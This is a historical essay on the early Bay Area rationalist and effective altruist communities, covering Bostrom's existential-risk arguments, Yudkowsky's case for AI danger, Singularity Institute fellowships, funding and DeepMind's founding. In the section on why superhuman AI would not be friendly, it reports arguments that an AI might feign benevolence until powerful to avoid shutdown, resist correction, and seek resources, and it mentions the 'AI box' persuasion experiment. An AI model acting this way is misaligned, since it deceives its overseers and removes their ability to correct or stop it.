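# The early Bay Area effective altruist and rationalist community, 2010 to 2016, and how it came to focus on existential risk from AI

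## Before 2010: the ideas and organisations already in place

Between about 2010 and 2016, a few hundred people around San Francisco Bay came to regard artificial intelligence as a threat to human survival. Most of them belonged to the rationalist community, the effective altruism movement, or both. The rationalists had gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to practise clearer reasoning. Effective altruism, which began largely in Oxford, is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and at first its best-supported cause was global poverty. By the middle of the decade, many effective altruists were also worried about AI, as was Open Philanthropy, which gives away part of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

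The arguments that persuaded this community were several years old by 2010, and so were some of its organisations. Both came from people in different cities who mostly did not yet work together.

### Existential risk and astronomical waste

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically cutting short humanity's potential. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, who defined it at the start of the 2000s. Under his definition, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived, but a plague that killed a billion people would not if the rest could rebuild. Newcomers could easily miss this wider meaning, as Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, did at first. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had taken the phrase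 to mean extinction alone.

Bostrom gave his reason for putting such risks first in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper of about five pages. He addressed it mainly to utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. He argued that with very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happily in the part of the universe humanity can reach. Each year of delay in getting there therefore means that some of those happy lives are never lived.

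Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people would be alive at any one time. A century-long life lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion. He also made an estimate for minds running on computers. If one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and a human brain needs 10¹⁷, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second, though his argument does not depend on this larger number.

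Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains one per cent of the total, or ten million years' worth. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years in exchange for that one point. Bostrom, allowing for galaxies that last several billion years, put the figure at more than ten million. He summarised the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!"

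The number of lives multiplies both sides of that comparison, so it cancels out. It matters when someone weighs existential risk against a more ordinary good. Ten billion people around each of 10¹³ stars, for ten million centuries, makes 10³⁰ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by even one in a billion would then be worth 10²¹ lives in expectation, far more than any malaria charity could save. Later writers mostly meant this second comparison. According to the EA Forum's *astronomical waste*, they tend to use the phrase for the cost of never expanding into space, or of doing so badly, whereas Bostrom used it for the cost of delay.

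The argument can be disputed at several points. It treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable with a death, and many philosophers deny that it is one. Bostrom answered that people who care only about those already alive should still fear extinction, which would kill those people and end any hope they had of very long lives, although they would also have more reason to want technology developed quickly. The argument also depends on much of the universe being unoccupied. Peter recommended the paper in a 2007 blog post, also titled *Astronomical Waste*, and suggested that some readers would overestimate the chance that other civilisations already occupy most of the universe.

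The largest gap in the argument is that the arithmetic does not show which dangers are real or whether money can reduce them. Karnofsky, who would publish a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012, was unsure when he first encountered the argument whether there was any realistic threat of extinction that governments were not already handling. AI was the only strong candidate people offered him.

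### Why a superhuman AI would not be friendly by default

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines would soon surpass human intelligence. In 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Bostrom introduced the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, was the fullest early statement of the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, used the term "Friendly AI" for what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue what people want. He wrote that he had found no major earlier works on the subject to cite.

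Yudkowsky's case begins with the range of possible minds. All human beings share one basic design, so people expect any intelligent thing to want roughly what they want. Two AIs, he wrote, might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a later summary by the institute he co-founded, states the point in its usual form, that almost any goal can go with great intelligence, including making paperclips. The point applies to pessimists as well as optimists, and Yudkowsky mocked both for what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, cure cancer or wipe out humanity, but it does not follow that it would want to.

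Competition for resources makes an arbitrary goal dangerous. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed the robot rebellion of films. They argued that people need energy and matter to stay alive, and that an AI with almost any large goal could use the same energy and matter, even without malice. They added that such a system might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise shut it down before it achieved its goal. They drew on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that many kinds of advanced AI would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

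Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI good goals was far harder than it sounds, because human values are complicated and a nearly correct copy of them may be worth almost nothing. In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, he argued that a future shaped by anything less than a detailed and reliable inheritance of human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. MIRI compared the task to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone who is ninety per cent the right person. An alien species with all our values except our dislike of boredom, for example, might spend its resources replaying one perfect experience for ever.

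Yudkowsky took his worked example from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and posture, and make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that during development such a machine could produce smiling faces only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it had the power to rearrange matter, it could satisfy the same goal by filling the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. He argued that the machine might understand that its programmers had not meant this, but that understanding would not by itself change its goal. Hibbard disputed the criticism, answering that Yudkowsky's analogy with a misled image classifier did not apply to machines that learn from reward, and pointed out that he had since revised the proposal.

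The last step in the argument is that AI could improve quickly. If it improved slowly, people could notice a bad goal and correct it. Yudkowsky compared an AI that improves itself to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement yields fewer than 1,700 in all and the process dies out. At 1.0006 it can grow without limit. A tiny change in the design could therefore make the difference between years of slow progress and a sudden leap, after which nobody could switch the machine off or rewrite it if it resisted.

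From these claims Yudkowsky concluded that researchers had to solve the problem before anyone built such a machine. He did not think this hopeless, since an AI with good goals would try to keep them as it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The task was to choose a mind that prefers to be friendly, and to prove as far as possible that it would stay friendly. This approach relied more on mathematics than on politics. Yudkowsky expected little from limits on supercomputers, and the 2010 paper said that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce.

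None of this rested on experiments, and in 2006 there were no AI systems suitable for testing it. The claim about possible minds is the easiest to defend, because it asserts only that a dangerous AI could exist. The argument that catastrophe is likely also requires that human values be fragile and that takeoff be fast, and Yudkowsky supported these claims mainly with analogies. He acknowledged that he assumed very large jumps in intelligence partly out of caution, though he also thought them probable. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many competing projects to improve AI bit by bit and to learn from one another, so that no single machine would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), but neither convinced the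 other.

### The organisations and their founders

Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the aim it first declared for tax purposes was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. From 2007 the institute's declared aim also included fostering a community of researchers.

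The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005 and found money and an audience there. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations over the following winter and then joined its board of advisers. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, took place at Stanford University in May 2006.

The blogs grew partly out of the Institute's trouble hiring programmers. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. He wrote most of it as blog posts. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky posted there on probability, evolution, self-deception and AI. In early 2009 he moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish too. (Timelines gives February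 for the founding, and the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong gives early March.) Readers who came for advice on clear thinking therefore met the argument about AI in the same series of posts.

GiveWell had nothing to do with this at the start. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance wanted to know where to give, but found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded. The foundations they asked for help refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to do the research full time. Karnofsky, then living in New York, introduced himself on the group's blog as a Harvard graduate who had spent three years at a hedge fund.

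In their early plan, issued under the name The Clear Fund, they promised to give grants to charities with the most "proven, effective, scalable" ways of helping people and to publish everything behind each decision. The plan covered the poorest people in the developing world and barriers to opportunity in New York City. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *a quest for the best* reported that the first assessments dealt with charities that helped disadvantaged New Yorkers find work. Karnofsky admitted to the Chronicle that he and Hassenfeld had underestimated how long a proper review would take.

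Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre on large questions about humanity's prospects, since its foundation in 2005. In November 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord had started by considering his own salary. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that an academic who kept living like a student could pay to cure some 42,000 people of blindness over a career, at about £24 each. Within a year, 64 people had joined Giving What We Can and pledged a total of $21 million.

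### Who already knew whom

At Oxford, Bostrom and Ord had published a paper together in 2006, *The Reversal Test*, on people's bias towards the status quo. Hanson connected Oxford to the bloggers as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute also sponsored Overcoming Bias, according to an archived Wikipedia entry, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Bostrom and Hanson both commented on drafts of Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter.

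Karnofsky began meeting people in the AI circle in 2007, the year he started GiveWell. According to his 2016 account, they included Michael Vassar, who became president of the Singularity Institute in 2009, and Carl Shulman, a young researcher. They referred him to Bostrom's paper and argued that AI was the existential risk most in need of attention. Karnofsky liked them, enjoyed Overcoming Bias, and found their blunt, explicit way of arguing natural. But he doubted that he should change his work because of them, and for years he did not. He was recalling these events nine years later, while explaining why he had changed his mind, but GiveWell's published plans from the time support his account in one respect, as they did not include AI.

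Shulman was involved in several of these communities before 2010. In 2005 he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out. Shulman let it out. He was active on Overcoming Bias from December 2006, according to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. He also wrote on Felificia, a web forum for utilitarians, where Ord and MacAskill also wrote at some point.

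The readerships overlapped less than the leading figures did. In *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, a GiveWell follower recalls that several people recommended Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2008 onwards, but that the posts held little interest until 2010, when someone shared a few about utilitarianism.

At the end of 2009, three groups would have spent the same donation quite differently. The Singularity Institute, in the Bay Area, wanted money for research on advanced AI, which did not yet exist. GiveWell, in New York, wanted proof that a charity's work succeeded before recommending it, and no project could provide that proof if it aimed to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened and from which humanity could not recover. In Oxford, Ord was asking people to give to the world's poorest, while Bostrom, his co-author, had argued that a utilitarian should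 put preventing extinction first.

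## 2009 to 2012: a blog's readers become a community around the Singularity Institute

Of these groups, only the Singularity Institute had a popular blog, LessWrong. Its readers lived all over the world and mostly knew one another from their comments. Over the next three years many of them met, and some moved to the Bay Area to live and work together. The institute encouraged this because it had few staff and little money and believed it needed exceptional people to work on its problem.

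### The Sequences, a Harry Potter story and the meetups

The most thorough introduction was the Sequences, several hundred linked essays on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky posted on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and finished in 2009. Anyone who read them all spent months following one author's reasoning and picked up a vocabulary that other readers shared. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype, wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings and arrange them by date on his phone. He spent most of a year reading them before he wrote to Yudkowsky, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018).

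Yudkowsky wanted to turn the essays into a book, and when the book went slowly he began a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He published it online in chapters from 2010 to 2015. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. The novel could reach people who would not have started an essay about probability. Yudkowsky signed it "Less Wrong", so readers curious about the author could find the blog.

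He explained in an author's note that he had started the story partly because he was stuck on the book and wanted to enjoy writing again, so he does not seem to have planned it as recruitment. A reader quoted the note in the comments on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a LessWrong post of May 2010. In the same discussion, at least one supporter defended him, insisting that he was busy with the book and not with fan fiction.

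Readers also arranged to meet. Yudkowsky announced a gathering of Overcoming Bias readers in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, for February 2008, and LessWrong readers in several cities later held regular meetups. These events lasted an evening and required no further commitment. People who wanted to be more involved could apply to live with the institute's researchers.

### The Visiting Fellows

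The Singularity Institute (SIAI) first took summer interns in 2008. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived in a big house in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the Bay, and worked on projects to reduce existential risk. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited others to join at any time of year. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute and later co-founded CFAR, a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops, wanted people who got things done, took rationality seriously and cared passionately about existential risk. She also listed many other advantages, including mathematical brilliance, legal training and an outgoing character.

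Salamon especially wanted to hear from people who doubted their own ability. She wrote that such shyness "destroys the world, by failing to save it". The institute paid for food, lodging and, if necessary, flights, but no wage. By the following spring it was advertising stays of one week to three months.

Some fellows wrote conference papers about how fast AI might improve or which goals it might develop. Others edited the LessWrong wiki, made popular videos, or worked on The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered probabilities for various events and saw what those implied. In the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, a Swedish software developer described giving up his holiday to spend five weeks there in 2009. He helped with the website for the institute's annual conference, worked on papers with Carl Shulman, played games, and argued about decision theory, the study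 of how an agent should choose. He had worried that he would not be talented enough to contribute.

Some fellows' visits led to longer involvement. Kaj Sotala, a fellow who kept a diary of his 2010 stay under the name xuenay, interviewed Mike Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics, in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume had come for the summer of 2009 and was still around the following spring. He had looked after the institute's computers while doing an internship at a start-up run by another of its supporters. Peter de Blanc, a fellow who wrote a mathematical paper in 2009, had become a research fellow by 2011. Another 2009 participant returned as a volunteer to write papers.

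Sotala also recorded a visit from Yudkowsky, who lived elsewhere. Yudkowsky had found a book much harder to write than a blog because nobody was responding as he went along, so he came to the house to see whether having people watch him write would help. Two days later, Yudkowsky worked at his own home with Sotala, who had previously read his posts from abroad, sitting beside him. Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day and asked Sotala to keep coming.

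Former fellows praised the programme. The Swedish developer had never met such clever and dedicated people, and another participant wrote that talking to people absorbed in these ideas was far more motivating than following the ideas online. These testimonials appeared beneath recruiting posts, so disappointed visitors may have kept quiet, but they suggest how the house affected people who already accepted the argument about AI. One reader admitted to having seen the essays and videos without realising that anyone was working on the problem. Meeting people who had rearranged their lives around the danger made it feel real, though it gave visitors no further evidence for it.

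The comments also contain early doubts about recruiting this way. One reader asked why the institute, if it really wanted to build a safe AI, was looking for help among a blog's mostly amateur readers instead of at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky answered that nobody yet knew what program to write, and that writing code before they did would be futile. He considered publishing his mathematical ideas a lower priority than finishing the book on rationality. Other commenters thought this was a mistake. One argued that good technical papers would do more to attract the rare people he needed, and another pointed out that donors who were not experts had little except academic standing to judge by.

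The terms also made it easier for students and people between jobs to come than for people with jobs, one of whom said that a month without pay would be hard to manage. One commenter, who was eighteen and had recently dropped out of high school, asked which skills to learn to be useful to the institute. Salamon replied that anyone serious about existential risk should email her, because people seemed to choose much better when they talked it over with others. She was offering help, but she was also encouraging very young people to talk through their life plans with the organisation that wanted to recruit them.

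The programme ended in March 2011. Jasen Murray, who was running it by then, told GiveWell in an interview with him and his colleagues that the fellows had recently been working on decision theory, ways to increase human intelligence, and why no other civilisations are visible in space (Karnofsky 2011, interview notes). A "Rationality Bootcamp", which ran from June to mid-August, replaced the programme. It taught clear thinking in general, which became CFAR's focus from 2012.

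### The Singularity Summits

Many more people encountered the institute at its annual conference than in its house. "Singularity" was a popular name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made the idea famous in optimistic books, and he, Thiel and the institute set up the Singularity Summit in 2006. The first Summit was at Stanford, and later ones were in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008, New York in 2009, San Francisco in August 2010, New York in 2011 and San Francisco in 2012.

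Admission to the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging and took on sponsors. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of the institute's tax returns, found that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577 and that the event first made a profit in 2010. That year's audience was reportedly the largest up to then, and recordings of the talks had reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online. The visiting fellows helped run the event.

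Not all the speakers shared the institute's fears, and many spoke about other things. The 2009 speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers and the machine intelligence theorist Marcus Hutter, as well as Yudkowsky and Salamon. Those in 2012 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. A sceptical reporter blogged from the 2009 Summit for The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society. The reporter had lunch with a British cabin maker and was amused by the variety of people the subject attracted.

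Salamon gave the first and last talks at that year's Summit. In the last she argued that people act out roles, such as that of a doctor, when a little calculation about their goals would serve them better. The reporter for The New Atlantis was unimpressed and wondered whether she had chosen to speak at conferences to maximise her income. Her opening talk impressed a blogger who was interested in reducing suffering and already thought in terms of doing the most good. *Excellent Introduction to SIAI* (2009) praised the talk for explaining the institute's reasons simply, without much of the futurism that usually came with them.

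The Summit also drew people who were undecided about the institute. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that people were wrong to laugh at the subject. He did not think the institute was a good place to donate, but he planned to attend that summer's Summit and encouraged interested readers to go too.

Singularity University, an education company Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit's name in 2012, and the institute dropped "singularity" from its own name a few months later. Timelines treats the sale as part of a wider separation between AI safety and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

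Kurzweil had many more readers than Yudkowsky, yet no comparable community of people worried about AI formed around him. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* made this point to Metz, a New York Times reporter who had compared belief in the singularity to religion. If that comparison explained everything, Kurzweil's books should have had the greater effect. Part of the reason may be that Yudkowsky's readers had a site where they could argue back, and some of them had a house to go to. They also believed that the outcome depended on what they did, while Kurzweil's readers could look forward to the future he described.

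### Who paid

A few wealthy people kept the institute going. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of what it raised from the public that year. The reader who compiled these figures from the institute's tax returns for *SIAI* had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts. The returns also showed a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the institute took in $631,794. In 2011 it was still trying to recover the money through the courts, and it did not have enough in reserve to pay for a full year's work.

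In February 2011 the institute's staff gave Karnofsky rough figures for its spending, which came to about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. The fellows cost another $15,000 a month. Over a year, the four salaries and the fellows' programme would come to about $406,000, roughly four-fifths of the total. The institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of its income.

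Shared living made the research very cheap. The institute published price lists for donors, and *Excellent Introduction to SIAI* reproduced one for a paper on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. An average conference paper took one person 1.25 months. The institute multiplied this by 1.5 because the topic was difficult, which gave about 1.9 months, and estimated that a skilled full-time researcher cost $2,400 a month. Labor therefore came to $4,560. Conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400, for a total of $5,960 to produce a paper on a question that almost nobody else was studying.

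The fellows also helped to bring in money. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations, although they gave no breakdown. *SIAI* was written by one donor who became curious about the institute after reading about the fellows and the bootcamp. This donor promised to pay for someone to attend a shorter version of the bootcamp and, after studying the accounts, decided to give more.

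Thiel supported many unusual causes at the time, including research on ageing and plans for floating cities. According to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a 2024 LessWrong post, he also spent many years funding Leverage Research, whose staff largely lived together. Popular Science reported that by 2018 his foundation had given the institute $1.6 million. He appears to have stopped donating in this area after 2015.

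Unlike Thiel, Tallinn started as a reader and became a donor later. He had sold his shares in Skype and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he came across one of Yudkowsky's early essays. After a year of reading, he emailed Yudkowsky, and in about 2009 they talked for four hours in a bakery café in Millbrae. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts". Tallinn then gave the institute $5,000, enough by its own estimate to pay one researcher for about two months. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

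Tallinn had tried to test the argument first. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and had found no one. They offered this as an endorsement, and Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help to change his mind. Tallinn had done more checking than most donors do, but a few days of conversations is a short test of a claim about the distant future, and he had already spent a year reading one side of the case. Karnofsky also noticed that most of the experts he looked to ignored the institute's arguments. The lack of a rebuttal could mean that the arguments were strong, or that the people best able to answer them had never tried.

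### How DeepMind met its first investor

In the summer of 2010, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were about to found a company in London to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and then a designer of computer games. Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, already knew Yudkowsky's circle. Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. Hardly anyone in Britain would invest in a company whose first product was probably more than ten years away, so they looked for investors in California and turned to Thiel.

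In Hassabis's own version, he met Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reported that he told The New York Times that year that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the game rather than his company. He said that the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but have quite different strengths, and that the best players understood the tension between them. Thiel was interested enough to see all three founders the next day, and he later invested about $2.25 million.

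Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography published in 2026, said that Hassabis and Thiel first met at the Summit. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he told the same chess story and said the pitch followed at Thiel's house a day later. He said the investment was two million dollars for half of the company. LittleSis, a website on the connections of powerful people, reproduces, without naming the author, a passage in which Hassabis also meets Thiel at the conference.

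Neither version explains how the founders came to meet Thiel. According to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a part in the introduction, but in vaguer terms.

The accounts are consistent if the party took place around the time of the Summit, which was held on 14 and 15 August 2010 and included talks by both Hassabis and Legg. They differ mainly in emphasis. Hassabis told a story about his own preparation, and opening a conversation with chess makes a better anecdote than being introduced by a third person. His year of preparation suggests that he would have tried to reach Thiel even without Yudkowsky and the Summit. They made it much easier, but there is less reason to think that DeepMind would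 never have met Thiel otherwise.

Thiel's money would have been harder to replace. Mallaby said that DeepMind's founders had no alternative and that nobody else was "crazy enough" to back them. That may be slightly too strong, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists Horizons Ventures alongside Thiel's Founders Fund when the company raised money in February 2011. Without Thiel, though, the company would at least have started later or smaller.

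Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. When a LessWrong post stated that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he replied that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about one per cent. He also served as a director of the company, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, and so could see its work from the inside.

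The institute's largest donor and one of its most devoted readers therefore both put money into a company that was trying to build the technology the institute feared. The institute did not invest, and its staff were very careful about their own work. In the same month that DeepMind raised its first money, Karnofsky suggested that the staff prove their ability by patenting or selling something useful. They answered that any knowledge that helped people build general AI could be dangerous. But they also cited Google's hiring of a friend of the community to work on general AI as a sign that outsiders took them seriously.

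Wanting to build general AI and wanting to make it safe were easier to combine in 2010 than they look today. The Summit welcomed anyone who believed that general AI was possible, because such people were rare, and founders and safety researchers could sound much alike. According to passages of Mallaby's book quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but he hoped that a single group of elite scientists would build superintelligence carefully and in seclusion. Anyone who shared that hope could see an investment in DeepMind as a contribution to safety, though the hope depended on DeepMind staying ahead and nobody else starting a rival.

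Thiel's first investment in DeepMind was larger than everything his foundation is known to have given the institute by 2018, and about four times what the institute spent in a year. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more. The founders, short of money, sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a price usually estimated at $500 million to $660 million. Founders Fund then owned about 27 per cent of the shares, more than any of the founders, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. At a price of $600 million, its stake was worth about $164 million.

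Hassabis also met Elon Musk through Thiel, who had backed both men. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build a rocket and follow him there, and according to Mallaby, Musk fell silent. Musk bought a small stake in DeepMind and later tried to buy the whole company, but Google acquired it instead. In 2015 he and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a rival, and Altman has since called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it.

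## 2009 to 2013: effective altruism gets its organisations, its name and a Bay Area base

While LessWrong readers were moving into shared houses near San Francisco, most of the people who would build effective altruism lived elsewhere. A group in Oxford was asking how much of their income to give away, and GiveWell was in New York, reviewing charities. By the summer of 2013, GiveWell had moved to San Francisco, and people from Oxford had spent a week in a Bay Area house with the staff of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

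### A pledge and a careers service in Oxford

Giving What We Can grew out of an exam essay. In 2005 Toby Ord, then a graduate student in philosophy, chose a question on whether people ought to give up a luxury whenever that would save a life. He read Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who had argued in 1972 that ignoring distant people in poverty is like walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Ord decided to give away most of his lifetime earnings. Other people asked to join him, and in 2006 he began to plan an organisation for them.

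He was still planning it in the spring of 2009, when he met William MacAskill, a younger philosophy student who had spent the previous summer raising money for the charity Care International. MacAskill was frustrated that academics who accepted Singer's argument rarely acted on it. Ord and MacAskill told a conference in San Francisco in 2016 that they had met in a college graveyard, planning to talk for an hour, and had talked for five. Ord spoke about intestinal worms, animal welfare and the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit that health economists use to compare treatments. He also said he worried about existential risk, and MacAskill thought he was "literally insane". But Ord was already giving away £2,000 of a student's income, which impressed MacAskill so much that he dropped his other projects to help.

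Giving What We Can started that November with 23 members who had taken its ten per cent pledge. Ord sent out the pledge forms from his dining table. Reporters liked the story but kept telling him that nobody else would do it. The first charity it recommended was the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. By 2016 Giving What We Can had almost 2,000 members and was gaining more than 23 every fortnight.

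MacAskill and Ben Todd, another Oxford student, quietly launched a careers project in February 2011. (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the founding to October.) They first called it High Impact Careers, then briefly 70,000 Hours, and finally 80,000 Hours, roughly the number of hours in forty years of forty-hour weeks. Ord recalled that nobody else was studying how much good a career did. Existing advice on ethical careers was mainly about avoiding harm.

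Their most striking advice was to consider "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. MacAskill made the case in an article called *To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity*, reprinted in the *EA Handbook*, an early collection of the movement's writings. He argued that a good charity usually has several strong applicants for a post, so if one of them goes into banking instead, the charity hires somebody nearly as good. Whoever would otherwise have taken the banking job would probably have given little away. If the new banker donates £50,000 a year, a charity can pay two extra workers £25,000 each.

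The argument rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the well-paid work does little harm, which critics dispute. Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that funds work on climate change, told MIT Technology Review for *Inside effective altruism* (2022) that people make huge fortunes only at other people's expense. The second is that charities lack money more than they lack able staff. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main organisations began to play down earning to give in about 2015, partly because billionaires had by then promised so much money that skilled people seemed scarcer. By 2016 Todd thought the question of who would otherwise fill a job mattered less than he had first supposed.

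Earning to give could support any cause. Giving What We Can concentrated on global poverty, but a careers adviser could ask which problem was most important without assuming the answer. Someone who feared AI could, by the same reasoning, take a job in finance and donate to the Singularity Institute.

### Seventeen people choose a name

In 2011 the two Oxford groups planned to register as a single charity so that they could hire staff, and they needed a name for it. They also wanted a word for the kind of person they hoped to attract, because the only common one was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". In October MacAskill complained to his colleagues that "do-gooder" was the current term, "and it sucks". He later went back through the old emails and published what he found as *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014).

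Seventeen people took part in the decision, including MacAskill, Ord, Todd, Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan, who would be among the charity's first employees, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher interested in the far future. One of the group sorted everyone's suggestions into three columns and asked the others to combine words from them. The first column had words for a person or an outlook, such as altruist, utilitarian and "benetarian". The second had adjectives, including hardcore, rational, optimal and effective, and the third had words for an organisation, such as alliance, institute and centre.

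This produced fifteen candidates, including the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won the vote easily. MacAskill dates the vote to 5 December 2011 in his history, but to 3 December in an academic paper, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He had argued for "effective altruism", while Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism" and people at Leverage Research in the Bay Area preferred "strategic altruism", but nobody felt strongly. Morgan (2013), in a diary called *Effective Altruism Summit*, was glad that "rational altruism" had lost, because it sounded pretentious.

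MacAskill did not expect the public to hear the name. The Centre was to be only a legal entity, and he thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage, disagreed and turned out to be right. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight names then in use, including Optimal Philanthropy and Efficient Charity, and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013 he added a note that people seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". Singer used the term in a TED talk that went online in May 2013, and MacAskill thought the talk finally established it.

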